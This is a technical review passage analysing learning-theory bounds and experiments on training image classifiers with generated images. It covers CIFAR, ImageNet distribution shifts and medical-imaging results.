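The mismatch between $P$ and $G$ enters the bound as the *total variation distance* $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if 10% of real images and 4% of generated ones show a dog on a lead, $d$ is at least 0.06. A classifier making a mistake is also an event, so any classifier's error rates on real and generated images differ by at most $d$.

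Suppose the developers had unlimited draws from the mixture and training always found the classifier with the lowest error on it. That classifier could still be the wrong choice for real images. Its error on real images may be higher than on the mixture, by at most $\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}d$, since only the generated share of the mixture differs from $P$. The classifier that is best on real images may also look worse on the mixture than it really is, by up to the same amount. Adding the two gives the largest possible cost of the mismatch:

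$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}d$$

With $d = 0.1$, this is 10 percentage points of extra error at α = 1 and almost 18 at α = 8. As Zheng and colleagues point out, drawing more samples does not reduce $d$. Reducing it requires a better generator.

### The other terms of the bound

With a finite training set of $n$ real images, the bound of Kua and Song has four further parts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

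$$R(\hat f_\alpha) - R(f^\star) \lesssim \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}d + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}} + S + \frac{T\log n}{1+\alpha}\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \hat R(\hat f_\alpha)$$

Here $R$ is the error rate on real images, $\hat f_\alpha$ is the trained classifier and $f^\star$ is the best classifier in its model class, so the left side is the excess risk. The sign ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

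The square root is the sample-size term, which reflects chance variation in which images ended up in the training set. It falls as generated images are added, and it is the only place where a larger α clearly helps.

$S$ depends on *algorithmic stability*. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting classifier. Its stability constant $\beta$ is the largest change in the classifier's loss on any labelled image after such a replacement, for a training set of $(1+\alpha)n$ examples, and

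$$S = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{1+\alpha}\,\beta\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{\log n + \alpha\log(\alpha n)}{1+\alpha}\,\beta\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

If the loss counts mistakes, replacing one image can flip a prediction, so the only safe value of $\beta$ is 1. With 10,000 real images and $\alpha = 1$, the left-hand part of $S$ multiplies $\beta$ by 50, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Kua and Song therefore do not interpret $S$ numerically.

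$T$ measures how much the generator depends on the particular images it learned from. It is the largest change, in total variation distance, that replacing one real training image can make to the distribution of the whole batch of αn samples. A generator that copied its training images would have a large $T$, because a replaced image would no longer appear among the samples. $T$ is zero for a generator trained independently of the classifier's data. Nobody has measured $T$ for the image generators in these experiments.

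The last term, $\hat R(\hat f_\alpha)$, is the classifier's error rate on its own training mixture. Zheng and colleagues did not have this term because they bounded the gap between the error on real data and the error on the training set. That gap can shrink while the classifier gets no better. In one of their simulations, with two Gaussian classes, 10 real examples and up to 100 features, the gap became much smaller as they added up to 50 generated examples per real one. But their classifier was the average of the examples, with the sign flipped for one class, and their generator drew its samples around those same class averages. If the classes are equally common, such samples add only noise to the classifier. The gap probably shrank because the training error rose, since 500 examples are harder to fit than 10.

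Kua and Song avoid this problem by splitting the excess risk into three differences:

$$[R(\hat f_\alpha) - \hat R(\hat f_\alpha)] + [\hat R(\hat f_\alpha) - \hat R(f^\star)] + [\hat R(f^\star) - R(f^\star)]$$

Zheng and colleagues' theorem bounds the left-hand bracket. The middle bracket is at most the training error, because error rates can't be negative. For the right-hand bracket, Kua and Song apply the same theorem to an imaginary algorithm that always returns $f^\star$, whatever the data. Its output never changes, so its stability constant is zero.

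### How small the mismatch has to be

If we leave out stability, dependence and training error, the bound is a trade-off between the sample-size term and the mismatch term. For 10,000 real images and no generated ones, the sample-size term is about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, ignoring constants and the factor in δ. Even if generated images removed this term entirely, the bound would improve by only about one percentage point. The table shows how small $d$ must be for the bound to improve.

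| Mixing ratio α | Fall in the sample-size term | Mismatch cost | Value of $d$ at which they cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.33 $d$ | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0.0029 | 1.00 $d$ | 0.0029 |
| 8 | 0.0067 | 1.78 $d$ | 0.0038 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 2.00 $d$ | 0.0050 |

The generator would have to match the real distribution to within half a percentage point on every conceivable event.

According to Zheng and colleagues, generated data make learning faster only if $d$ shrinks faster than the larger of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\beta\log n$. For GANs, they use an upper limit on $d$ that shrinks only like $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$, which is about 0.17 at 10,000 images. They conclude that GAN samples are unlikely to help much when real data are plentiful, but can still reduce the error by a constant factor when the training set is small and the classifier overfits badly. Because the 0.17 is only an upper limit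 on the GAN's mismatch, it doesn't prove that GAN samples do harm.

The simplified bound also gives strange advice about how many images to add. Let $s = 1/\sqrt{1+\alpha}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as α grows. The two terms then add up to

$$2d(1-s^2) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This curve is concave in $s$, so its lowest point is always at one end, and the best choice is either no generated images or infinitely many. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, criticise the standard analysis for the same all-or-nothing result, which does not fit what experimenters see. They treat the generator as a regulariser and minimise a loss that gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the real examples and $\lambda$ to the generator's whole distribution. Their bound on the test error is U-shaped in $\lambda$, because some weight on the generator makes training more stable but too much lets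 its errors dominate. In a simplified regression setting, the best number of generated examples rises with the noise in the real labels and falls as the generator's distribution gets further from the real one. They report U-shaped test error on CIFAR-10 and on a set of brain scans.

### The ceiling on any gain

One part of the theory needs no assumption about the generator. Let $\hat f_0$ be the classifier trained on the real images alone. Both it and $\hat f_\alpha$ belong to the same model class, so neither can have a lower error than $f^\star$. The gain from adding generated images therefore satisfies

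$$R(\hat f_0) - R(\hat f_\alpha) \le R(\hat f_0) - R(f^\star)$$

The right side is the excess risk of the classifier trained only on real images. A classifier that is already close to the best in its class has little to gain, however good the generator is. The same limit applies to adding more real images.

Since $R(f^\star)$ is unknown, in practice one can only bound the gain by the classifier's total error rate. In the experiments of Kua and Song, a ResNet-18 trained on real images classified 94.85% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, so it could gain at most 5.15 percentage points. A ConvNeXt-V2 classified 82.52% correctly, so it could gain up to 17.48 points.

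### A detector that separates real from generated images

A good generator can still be far from meeting the bound's condition. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110, a deep image classifier, to tell real CIFAR-10 images from samples of EDM, a diffusion model they had trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The classifier was right more than 98% of the time.

That accuracy implies a minimum for $d$. Let $A$ be the event that the detector labels an image as real. With equal numbers of real and generated images, its accuracy is

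$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - G(A)) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P(A) - G(A))$$

An accuracy of 0.98 gives $P(A) - G(A) = 0.96$, so $d$ is at least 0.96. This holds only if the detector was tested on images it had not been trained on, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether it was. They got similar results with Stable Diffusion's imitations of ImageNet pictures, with accuracy over 98% for whole images and over 90% for small patches.

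With $d = 0.96$, the mismatch term in the bound is 0.96 at α = 1, which allows the error to rise by 96 percentage points, and 1.6 at α = 5, which does not restrict the error. Yet when Wang and colleagues added EDM images to the 50,000 real ones, a ResNet-110's accuracy rose from 93.42% to 95.35% at α = 1 and to 96.42% at α = 5. The classifier at α = 5 took six times as many optimiser steps, so part of the gain may come from longer training. Even if all of it did, the generated images did not raise the error by as much as the bound allows.

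The total variation distance takes the worst case over every possible event, including events defined by faint pixel statistics unrelated to whether a picture shows a frog or a ship. The gain should depend on how much real and generated images differ in the features the task uses. Wang and colleagues compared the two sets using the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and found that they overlapped considerably.

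The bound can take this into account by stopping at an earlier step of the proof, which uses the largest difference between real and generated error rates over the classifiers in the model class instead of total variation distance. This is hardly an improvement for deep networks, because a class of networks that can detect generated images also contains networks that label generated images correctly and real ones wrongly. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, constructed such a classifier using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet pictures from four generators. Its error was 99.25% on the real images and at most 0.5% on the generated ones.

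No test on generated images alone could reveal this problem. However, Odunlami and colleagues found that among networks trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones. Ordinary training therefore does not seem to produce the worst case, although it exists. A bound that covered only the classifiers training produces would be much tighter, but nobody knows how to describe that set mathematically.

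Another option is to replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance, so that generated images with only a faint telltale pixel pattern count as close to real ones. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) gives a bound on the effect on the risk that shrinks as the generator becomes more faithful, and Shidani and colleagues use a similar distance. These results need to assume that small changes in an image cause only small changes in the loss. Odunlami and colleagues prove that without a restriction on the classifiers, a tiny Wasserstein distance guarantees nothing, because a flexible classifier can change its answer abruptly between a generated image and a nearby real one.

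### Better generators and larger gains

The bound may still be right about the direction of the effect even if it is wrong about the size, and several experiments test whether classifiers gain more from generators closer to the real data. Zheng and colleagues added up to a million generated images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, using an early GAN (cDCGAN), a much better one (StyleGAN2-ADA) and EDM. The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18.

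| Generated images added | Without cropping and flipping | With cropping and flipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.76 | 94.40 |
| cDCGAN, 100,000 | 86.80 | 93.92 |
| cDCGAN, 1 million | 86.47 | 92.60 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, 100,000 | 90.22 | 94.68 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, 1 million | 91.38 | 94.12 |
| EDM, 100,000 | 92.80 | 96.15 |
| EDM, 1 million | 96.28 | 97.50 |

The generators rank in the same order throughout. With conventional augmentation, only EDM gave a clear gain, and adding a million images from either GAN was worse than adding none. A classifier trained with a million generated images took 21 times as many steps as one trained on the real images alone. The GAN images did not help even with the extra steps, but those steps may account for part of EDM's gain.

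Kua and Song ran a broader test on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (its 100-class version), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and two medical sets, DermaMNIST (skin) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). For each, they trained their four own-data generators and four classifier architectures from scratch. ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2 are convolutional networks, which look for local patterns across the image. ViT and Swin-T are transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more data. All accuracies are averages over three seeds.

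They couldn't compute $d$ on images, so they estimated a lower bound. For each generator, they took 36 classifiers, trained on real images alone or on mixtures with that generator's samples, and compared each one's error on the real test set with its error on about 5,000 fresh samples. The largest difference is the estimate. The true total variation distance is probably far higher, but the estimate may be more relevant to the gain because it measures the mismatch through mistakes on the task.

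The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent, at α = 1. The last row gives the estimated lower bound on $d$.

| Classifier | Real images only | VAE | Diffusion | Score-based | Flow matching | Conventional augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66 | 72.62 | 75.93 | 75.85 | 74.92 | 76.85 |
| ViT | 58.69 | 58.97 | 63.06 | 63.07 | 62.40 | 61.29 |
| Swin-T | 58.66 | 58.63 | 63.93 | 64.47 | 63.01 | 61.41 |
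| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92 | 42.48 | 47.32 | 51.43 | 49.60 | 46.55 |
| Estimated mismatch | | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 | |

The VAE had by far the largest estimated mismatch and was the least useful generator for every classifier. The score-based model had the smallest mismatch and was best or nearly best. Kua and Song found the same tendency on five of the six datasets. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where the four estimates were close together (0.06 to 0.15) and most gains were near zero.

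On MNIST, worse-looking samples did not always have a larger measured mismatch. The VAE's digits had the worst Fréchet Inception Distance, 20.9 compared with 3.0 to 8.0 for the other models, but their estimated mismatch was only 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the diffusion model and 0.14 for the score-based one. At α = 1, ResNet-18 scored 99.64% with the VAE's samples, 99.25% with the diffusion model's and 99.58% with no generated samples. These differences are small, though the largest standard deviation on this dataset was only 0.17 points. Blurry digits may work well for training a digit classifier.

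Kua and Song calculated mismatch and gain from some of the same test errors, so the two measures are less independent than they look. They also used only one training run per generator, so bad luck in that run would look like a property of the generator's type.

The estimates also confirm that the bound is too pessimistic. CIFAR-10 has 45,000 training images after Kua and Song set some aside for validation, so the sample-size benefit is at most about 0.005. The lowest estimated mismatch on that dataset, 0.03 for the score-based model, is about six times that limit. Yet the model's samples raised ViT's accuracy from 85.44% to 92.73% at α = 8. The VAE's estimated mismatch was 0.77, but at α = 1 its samples changed the accuracy of ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2 by less than 0.1 points and lowered ResNet-18's by 1.5 points. A flexible network may easily tell such blurry images from real ones and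 learn to handle them separately, which would explain why they do little harm.

### Which classifiers gain

On CIFAR-10, the order of the gains was the reverse of the order of real-only accuracy. These are the results for the diffusion model at α = 8:

| Classifier | Real images only (%) | With generated images (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.85 | 94.74 | −0.11 |
| Swin-T | 87.67 | 93.41 | 5.74 |
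| ViT | 85.44 | 93.31 | 7.87 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52 | 91.94 | 9.42 |

On CIFAR-100, the same generator and mixing ratio raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy by almost 24 points and ResNet-18's by less than half a point. Kua and Song connect this difference with the ceiling on the gain. The ceiling is consistent with the difference but doesn't explain it, since ResNet-18 still got 23% of CIFAR-100 wrong and had plenty of room to improve. More likely, the weaker classifiers had too little training data for their design, or too few training steps, so almost any reasonable extra images would have helped. None of them, on either dataset, overtook the ResNet-18 trained only on real images, so choosing a better classifier would have helped more than generating 360,000 images.

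The comparison with conventional augmentation supports this reading. Every classifier already trained with random crops and flips, except on MNIST. Instead of generated samples, the baseline added real images that had been altered more heavily, at the same number of optimiser steps. For ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets, it beat all four generators at α = 1. For the other three architectures, it achieved about half to three quarters of the best generator's gain at that ratio. The generators still have an advantage on CIFAR, but it is much smaller than a comparison with the real-only classifier suggests.

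The medical datasets gave mixed results. On BloodMNIST, the score-based and flow-matching models had an estimated mismatch of 0.01, and at α = 8 they raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 96.97% to 98.09% and 98.19%, respectively. The diffusion model, with an estimated mismatch of 0.05, lowered its accuracy slightly. On DermaMNIST, which has only 6,306 training images, the diffusion model's estimated mismatch was 0.40, and at α = 8 its samples lowered the accuracy of all four classifiers by 1.1 to 5.0 points. The score-based model raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier on this dataset, from 78.35% to 82.83%, but lowered that of the other three.

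DermaMNIST is another example where a large distance did not reduce accuracy. One class makes up 67% of the test images, but Kua and Song added equal numbers from all seven classes. This difference in class frequencies alone puts any added set, generated or conventionally augmented, more than 0.5 from the real distribution. Conventional augmentation still raised the accuracy of all four classifiers at α = 8, by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

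Three studies disagree on whether generated samples help accurate classifiers on CIFAR-10, though all used residual networks with crops and flips. Kua and Song's ResNet-18 lost 0.3 to 0.5 points with samples from the three better generators at α = 1. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-110 gained 1.9 points at the same ratio, and Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained 1.8 with EDM samples at α = 2. Kua and Song gave their generators a fixed training budget and note that their diffusion model had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 11.0, compared with about 3.2 for a well-tuned one. Weaker generators may explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues' EDM samples scored 8.33, which is within the range of Kua and Song's three better generators. The two groups may have calculated the score differently, and their classifiers and training recipes also differed.

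### What changes when the test data are shifted

All of these accuracy tests used images from the same source as the real training images. They therefore measure ordinary generalisation and give no direct evidence about accuracy on sketches, images from new hospitals or images with unusual backgrounds.

The argument behind the mismatch cost extends to a shifted test set. Let $P'$ be the distribution of the test images, such as sketches, while $P$ remains the distribution of the training photographs. Comparing the mixture with $P'$ instead of $P$ gives a cost of

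$$2\left[\frac{1}{1+\alpha}d(P',P) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}d(P',G)\right]$$

Without generated images, the mismatch term is already $2d(P',P)$, because the training images are photographs and the test images are sketches. Generated images reduce this term whenever $G$ is closer to the test distribution than the photographs are. This condition is much easier to meet than the earlier one, which required nearly perfect samples.

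An own-data generator will rarely meet this condition. By the triangle inequality, $G$ can be closer to the sketches than the photographs are by at most $d(P,G)$, the generator's own error, and it is closer only if its mistakes happen to make the images more like sketches. An outside-data generator prompted for drawings could easily meet the condition. Shidani and colleagues extend their theory to this situation and conclude that generated examples of the target domain can offset a shift when combined with limited real data from elsewhere.

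However, the comparison would again be useless if it used total variation distance. A detector could separate photographs from sketches almost perfectly, and probably generated sketches from real ones too, so both distances would be close to 1. A measure like Kua and Song's, based on classifiers' mistakes, would be more informative, but it requires some labelled images from the shifted distribution, which developers often don't have.

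The maximum gain is also higher under a distribution shift, because it becomes the excess risk, on the shifted test set, of the classifier trained only on real images. That risk can be far larger than on ordinary images. The error rates of the ResNeXt-50 that Bansal and Grover trained on photographs limit the possible gain to 22 points on ImageNet and 75 on ImageNet-Sketch.

If neither the photographs nor the generated images resemble the test images, the training data do not determine how the classifier labels them. For training on generated data alone, Odunlami and colleagues prove that two classifiers can agree on everything the generator produces and give opposite answers on the region it misses. Which classifier a developer gets depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser, even with more samples of the same kind.

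## Results on shifted test sets with generators trained on outside data

A text-to-image model can generate images of things missing from a classifier's training photographs, which could bring the training data closer to a shifted test set. Bansal and Grover tested this in 2023 using Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training. They put the ImageNet class names into 80 prompt templates and generated 1.3 million images, about one for each ImageNet training photograph, which took about ten days on five graphics processors. They then trained classifiers from scratch on the photographs, the generated images or both.

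The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNeXt-50. The last two rows use images from a copy of Stable Diffusion trained further on ImageNet.

| Training data | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated images | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Photographs and generated images | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
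| Images from the fine-tuned generator | 38.1 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| Photographs and images from the fine-tuned generator | 78.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 37.5 |

Adding the generated images to the photographs left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 14 on ImageNet-R, but fell by 2.0 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ObjectNet. Across all five classifiers, however, ObjectNet accuracy rose by about one point, so the effect there is close to zero.

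Accuracy clearly rose only on the test sets closer to the generated images than to the photographs, as the mismatch argument predicts. As a rough measure of distance, Bansal and Grover computed the Fréchet Inception Distance from each source of training images to each test set for each class, then averaged over classes. The generated images were closer to ImageNet-Sketch, at 210 versus 248 for the photographs, and to ImageNet-R, at 190 versus 225. The photographs were closer to ImageNet-V2, at 179 versus 223 for the generated images, and to ObjectNet, at 224 versus 255.

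None of the 80 templates names an unusual place or angle, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether generated images could help with ObjectNet's new combinations, such as a chair lying on a bed.

### The weak classifier's high robustness score

On every test set, the classifier trained only on generated images did worse than the one trained on photographs. Yet such classifiers had an average effective robustness of 37.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 49.9 on ObjectNet, compared with 14.9 and 2.3 for classifiers trained on both kinds of image.

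Part of the explanation is that the straight-line baseline predicts accuracy below zero for classifiers this weak. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, Bansal and Grover reported 25.5 points of effective robustness for them, although they classified only 3.3% of the images correctly.

A logit baseline would give smaller but still positive scores. One such baseline assumes that the odds of a correct answer on a shifted set are always the same fraction of the odds on ImageNet, with that fraction taken from the ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs. Under this assumption, an ordinary classifier with 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 8% on ObjectNet. The classifier trained on generated images got 21.6% and 19.4%, about 17 and 11 points more.

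The rest probably comes from controlling for ImageNet accuracy alone, the problem Shi and colleagues identified. In one of their comparisons, models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, generally looked more robust than ImageNet models when the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, but less robust when they controlled for accuracy on YFCC images.

For a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's output, the matching standard test set would be held-out generated images, which classifiers handle very differently from photographs. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on photographs classified 55.9% of the generated images correctly, compared with 89.0% for one trained on both photographs and generated images. The effective robustness of the classifier trained only on generated images therefore mostly reflects a mismatch between its training data and the baseline. Its relative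 robustness was negative on all four shifted test sets.

### Prompts that name the test domain

The classifiers trained on both sources gained on sketches and renditions, but they had already been trained on other images of the same kinds. Of the 80 templates, 34 name something other than an ordinary photograph. They include "a sketch of a", "a drawing of a", "a tattoo of a", "a painting of a" and "a cartoon", as well as toys, sculptures and origami, which are much the same kinds of picture as in ImageNet-R. Six templates are for sketches, drawings or doodles. If every template was used equally often, the training set contained almost 100 such pictures per class, twice the number that ImageNet-Sketch uses for testing.

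Bansal and Grover took the templates from the developers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rather than writing them for these test sets. The result shows that a developer who knows that sketches are coming can prepare a classifier for them without collecting any. But because the templates overlap with the test sets, it doesn't show that the classifier would cope with a kind of image that nobody had thought to request.

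An experiment on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset with 130,000 photographs, partly separates the two. Bansal and Grover doubled the training set in several ways and averaged the accuracy of three classifiers. The table also includes a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and PixMix. DeepAugment distorts photographs as they pass through an image-to-image network, and PixMix blends them with fractals and other patterns.

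| Added to the photographs | ImageNet-100 | Sketch | R | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7 | 28.6 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 42.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a" | 87.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a" | 87.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 46.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, all 80 templates | 86.8 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 47.5 |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 86.7 | 27.9 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 46.1 |
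| PixMix | 85.3 | 32.7 | 56.6 | 73.7 | 43.9 |
| DeepAugment | 86.7 | 45.2 | 67.2 | 76.5 | 44.9 |

Prompts for plain photographs raised accuracy on sketches by 7 points, about a third of the 20 gained with all 80 templates. On ImageNet-R they gave almost half of the gain. These improvements did not require naming the test domain. They may come from more varied objects and backgrounds, or from Stable Diffusion sometimes producing drawings when prompted for a "photo". Changing "photo" to "rendition" brought the gain on sketches to nearly 18 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for the right kind of picture, and the variety of the templates added little.

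The results with the ImageNet diffusion model help to rule out longer training as the explanation. Its images also doubled the training set, so the classifiers took as many optimiser steps as with Stable Diffusion's images, but accuracy on sketches did not rise. Accuracy rose by 5 points on ImageNet-R and 4 on ObjectNet, so some gains on those test sets are possible without outside images. The ObjectNet result is weak evidence because only 13 of ObjectNet's classes are in ImageNet-100.

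DeepAugment is the strongest competitor to Stable Diffusion. It raised accuracy on sketches by 17 points without generating any sketches, probably because distorting textures makes a classifier rely more on shape. Bansal and Grover report average accuracies of 56.2% for photographs alone, 58.3% with the ImageNet diffusion model, 64.1% with DeepAugment and 66.0% with Stable Diffusion. Those averages include the unshifted test set; over the four shifted sets alone, they are 48.9%, 51.2%, 58.5% and 60.8%, in the same order. On the shifted sets, Stable Diffusion therefore beats photographs alone by about 12 points and DeepAugment by about 2.

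### Why fine-tuning the generator removed most of the gain

To make the generated images more like ImageNet, Bansal and Grover trained Stable Diffusion for one more pass through ImageNet's photographs and class labels, then generated another 1.3 million images and repeated the experiment. A classifier trained only on the new images scored 38.1% on ImageNet, compared with 32.4% for one trained on the earlier images, but only 9.4% on sketches, compared with 21.6%. Adding the earlier images to photographs had raised accuracy by 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 14 on ImageNet-R. Adding the new images raised it by only 3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and did not raise it on ImageNet-R.

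Fine-tuning makes the generator imitate the training photographs, which moves its output closer to them and further from sketches. The generator therefore loses the outside knowledge that made it useful for the shift. It becomes more like an own-data generator, and its results resemble those of the diffusion model trained only on ImageNet.

The prompts may also have contributed to the loss. Bansal and Grover describe the prompts for the fine-tuned model only as class labels. If these no longer contained words such as "sketch" and "tattoo", fine-tuning with the original templates might have led to a smaller loss.

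### Larger classifiers and prompts with 60 art styles

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, also left the generator unchanged but put more work into the prompts. Some ImageNet class names are ambiguous, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, so they had a language model list the possible meanings and used CLIP to pick the one that best matched the real photographs. The language model then wrote 600 scene descriptions per class, each with a foreground, a background, lighting and a camera angle. For half of the images, they replaced the word "photograph" in the prompt with one of 60 art styles.

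They also trained on batches with about as many real images as generated ones, however many generated images there were in total. In the ResNets, they used separate *batch normalisation* layers for real and generated images. These layers rescale a network's internal signals using averages over a batch, and a shared layer would mix the statistics of the two sources. Separate layers raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

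The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on ImageNet alone and on ImageNet plus generated images. DeiT is a family of vision transformers, here in small, base and large versions.

| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 79.3 | 72.2 → 75.1 | 25.0 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 30.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 74.8 → 76.9 | 27.9 → 33.3 | 27.1 → 31.2 |
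| ResNet-152 | 79.3 → 81.1 | 75.1 → 77.3 | 30.0 → 33.6 | 28.3 → 32.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.0 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 77.6 | 28.5 → 42.3 | 27.9 → 39.7 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 → 83.0 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 36.3 → 47.7 | 34.5 → 44.1 |
| DeiT-L | 82.2 → 83.5 | 78.8 → 79.5 | 39.9 → 50.0 | 37.2 → 46.5 |

The transformers gained about 10 to 14 points on sketches and renditions, and the ResNets about 4 to 8. (The two studies' scores on ImageNet-R are not comparable: similar networks trained on photographs got 24.6% here and 42.2% in Bansal and Grover's experiment, probably because of a different scoring method.)

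These classifiers also improved on ImageNet, so part of their gain under shift is what any more accurate classifier would show. With generated images added to its training set, ResNet-50 reached 79.3% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-152 trained on photographs alone. It scored 32.6% on sketches, compared with 30.0% for ResNet-152, and the two were equally accurate on ImageNet-V2. So only about 2.6 of the 7.6 points ResNet-50 gained on sketches look like effective robustness. The transformers did better in this comparison. With generated images, DeiT-S was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than a DeiT-B trained only on photographs, but 6 points more accurate on sketches.

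The ResNets gained less than the 15 points that Bansal and Grover found for a similar network. One possible reason is the separate normalisation. If test sketches pass through the layers meant for real photographs, the network normalises them with statistics that no generated sketch has influenced. The transformers have no batch normalisation and gained more, which fits this explanation, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

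Ordinary accuracy kept rising until there were six times as many generated images as photographs, and changed little after that. Azizi and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned Google's Imagen generator on ImageNet and found that ResNet-50 fell below its photographs-only accuracy once there were more than four times as many generated images as real ones. Yu and colleagues attribute that drop to the fine-tuning. But they also trained with balanced batches and separate layers, which may explain part of the difference. They could not rerun the earlier experiment with these methods because Azizi and colleagues had not released their generator or images. Bansal and Grover's comparison is better evidence about fine-tuning because it used the same classifier and the same number of images, though it tested only one mixing ratio.

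### Patients and hospitals unlike the training data

Distribution shifts are common in medicine, and developers usually can't describe them in a prompt. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and patients differ between countries. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on medical images, used the samples to train classifiers, and tested those classifiers on data from elsewhere. They report improvements as relative percentages, so a 5% increase is not an increase of 5 percentage points.

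For tissue slides, the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The diffusion model trained on about 300,000 labelled image patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from three hospitals. The test patches came from another hospital, which neither the diffusion model nor the classifier had trained on. Accuracy with generated images and random recolouring was 48.5% higher than without any augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than with recolouring alone. Since the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides, recolouring provides most of the improvement and the generated images add a little.

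Ktena and colleagues trained both the generator and the classifier on 201,055 chest X-rays from one collection, CheXpert, and tested the classifier on 17,723 from another, ChestX-ray14, which has different patients and equipment. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Adding generated images to the classifier's training data raised this measure, averaged over five conditions, by 5.2% on ChestX-ray14, a larger gain than on held-out CheXpert images. It also reduced the gap between male and female patients by 44.6%.

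The generator had trained on the classifier's own training images and others with uncertain labels, but on none from the new collection, so this result does not fit the explanation that generated images help by bringing in the test domain. Longer training does not explain the gain either, because every method used the same number of steps and the same batch size. Ktena and colleagues describe the diffusion model as a form of regularisation, which fits the earlier evidence that a learner can improve without new information. Their generated images may also have weakened misleading links between patient groups and diagnoses.

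The skin classifier learned to recognise 27 conditions from labelled images of 16,530 cases in Hawaii and California. The main test set held 6,639 images from Australia, mostly of high-risk conditions. Ktena and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of high-risk cases that the classifier caught. In one experiment, they cut the images of the less common sex in the training data to at most 100. Generated images then raised sensitivity by 27.3% on patients like those in the training set and by 63.5% on the Australian patients.

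The skin experiment has a similar weakness to the sketch templates. The diffusion model had trained on unlabelled images from Australia and from Colombia, the source of a third test set, so the Australian population was new to the classifier but not to the generator. The group that was scarce in training was also more common than average in the Australian set, so rebalancing the training data should help especially there. A developer who can get unlabelled images from the target clinic could use the method in the same way, but the experiment is not evidence about clinics from which no images are available.

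*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* (2022) describes HealthGen, which learns from intensive-care records and can generate patient groups with a different mix of characteristics from the real data. Training on the generated records reduced unfair differences between groups in some settings. The test covers groups that are rare in the training data, which is a milder shift than moving to a new hospital.

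### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies with newer generators measure different things, and few of them repeat the 2023 experiments directly. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested classifiers on images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and the like. Such corruptions are a poor guide to natural shifts, but the study is useful because generated images replaced some of the real ones in each epoch instead of adding to them, so every classifier trained for the same number of steps per epoch as the baseline.

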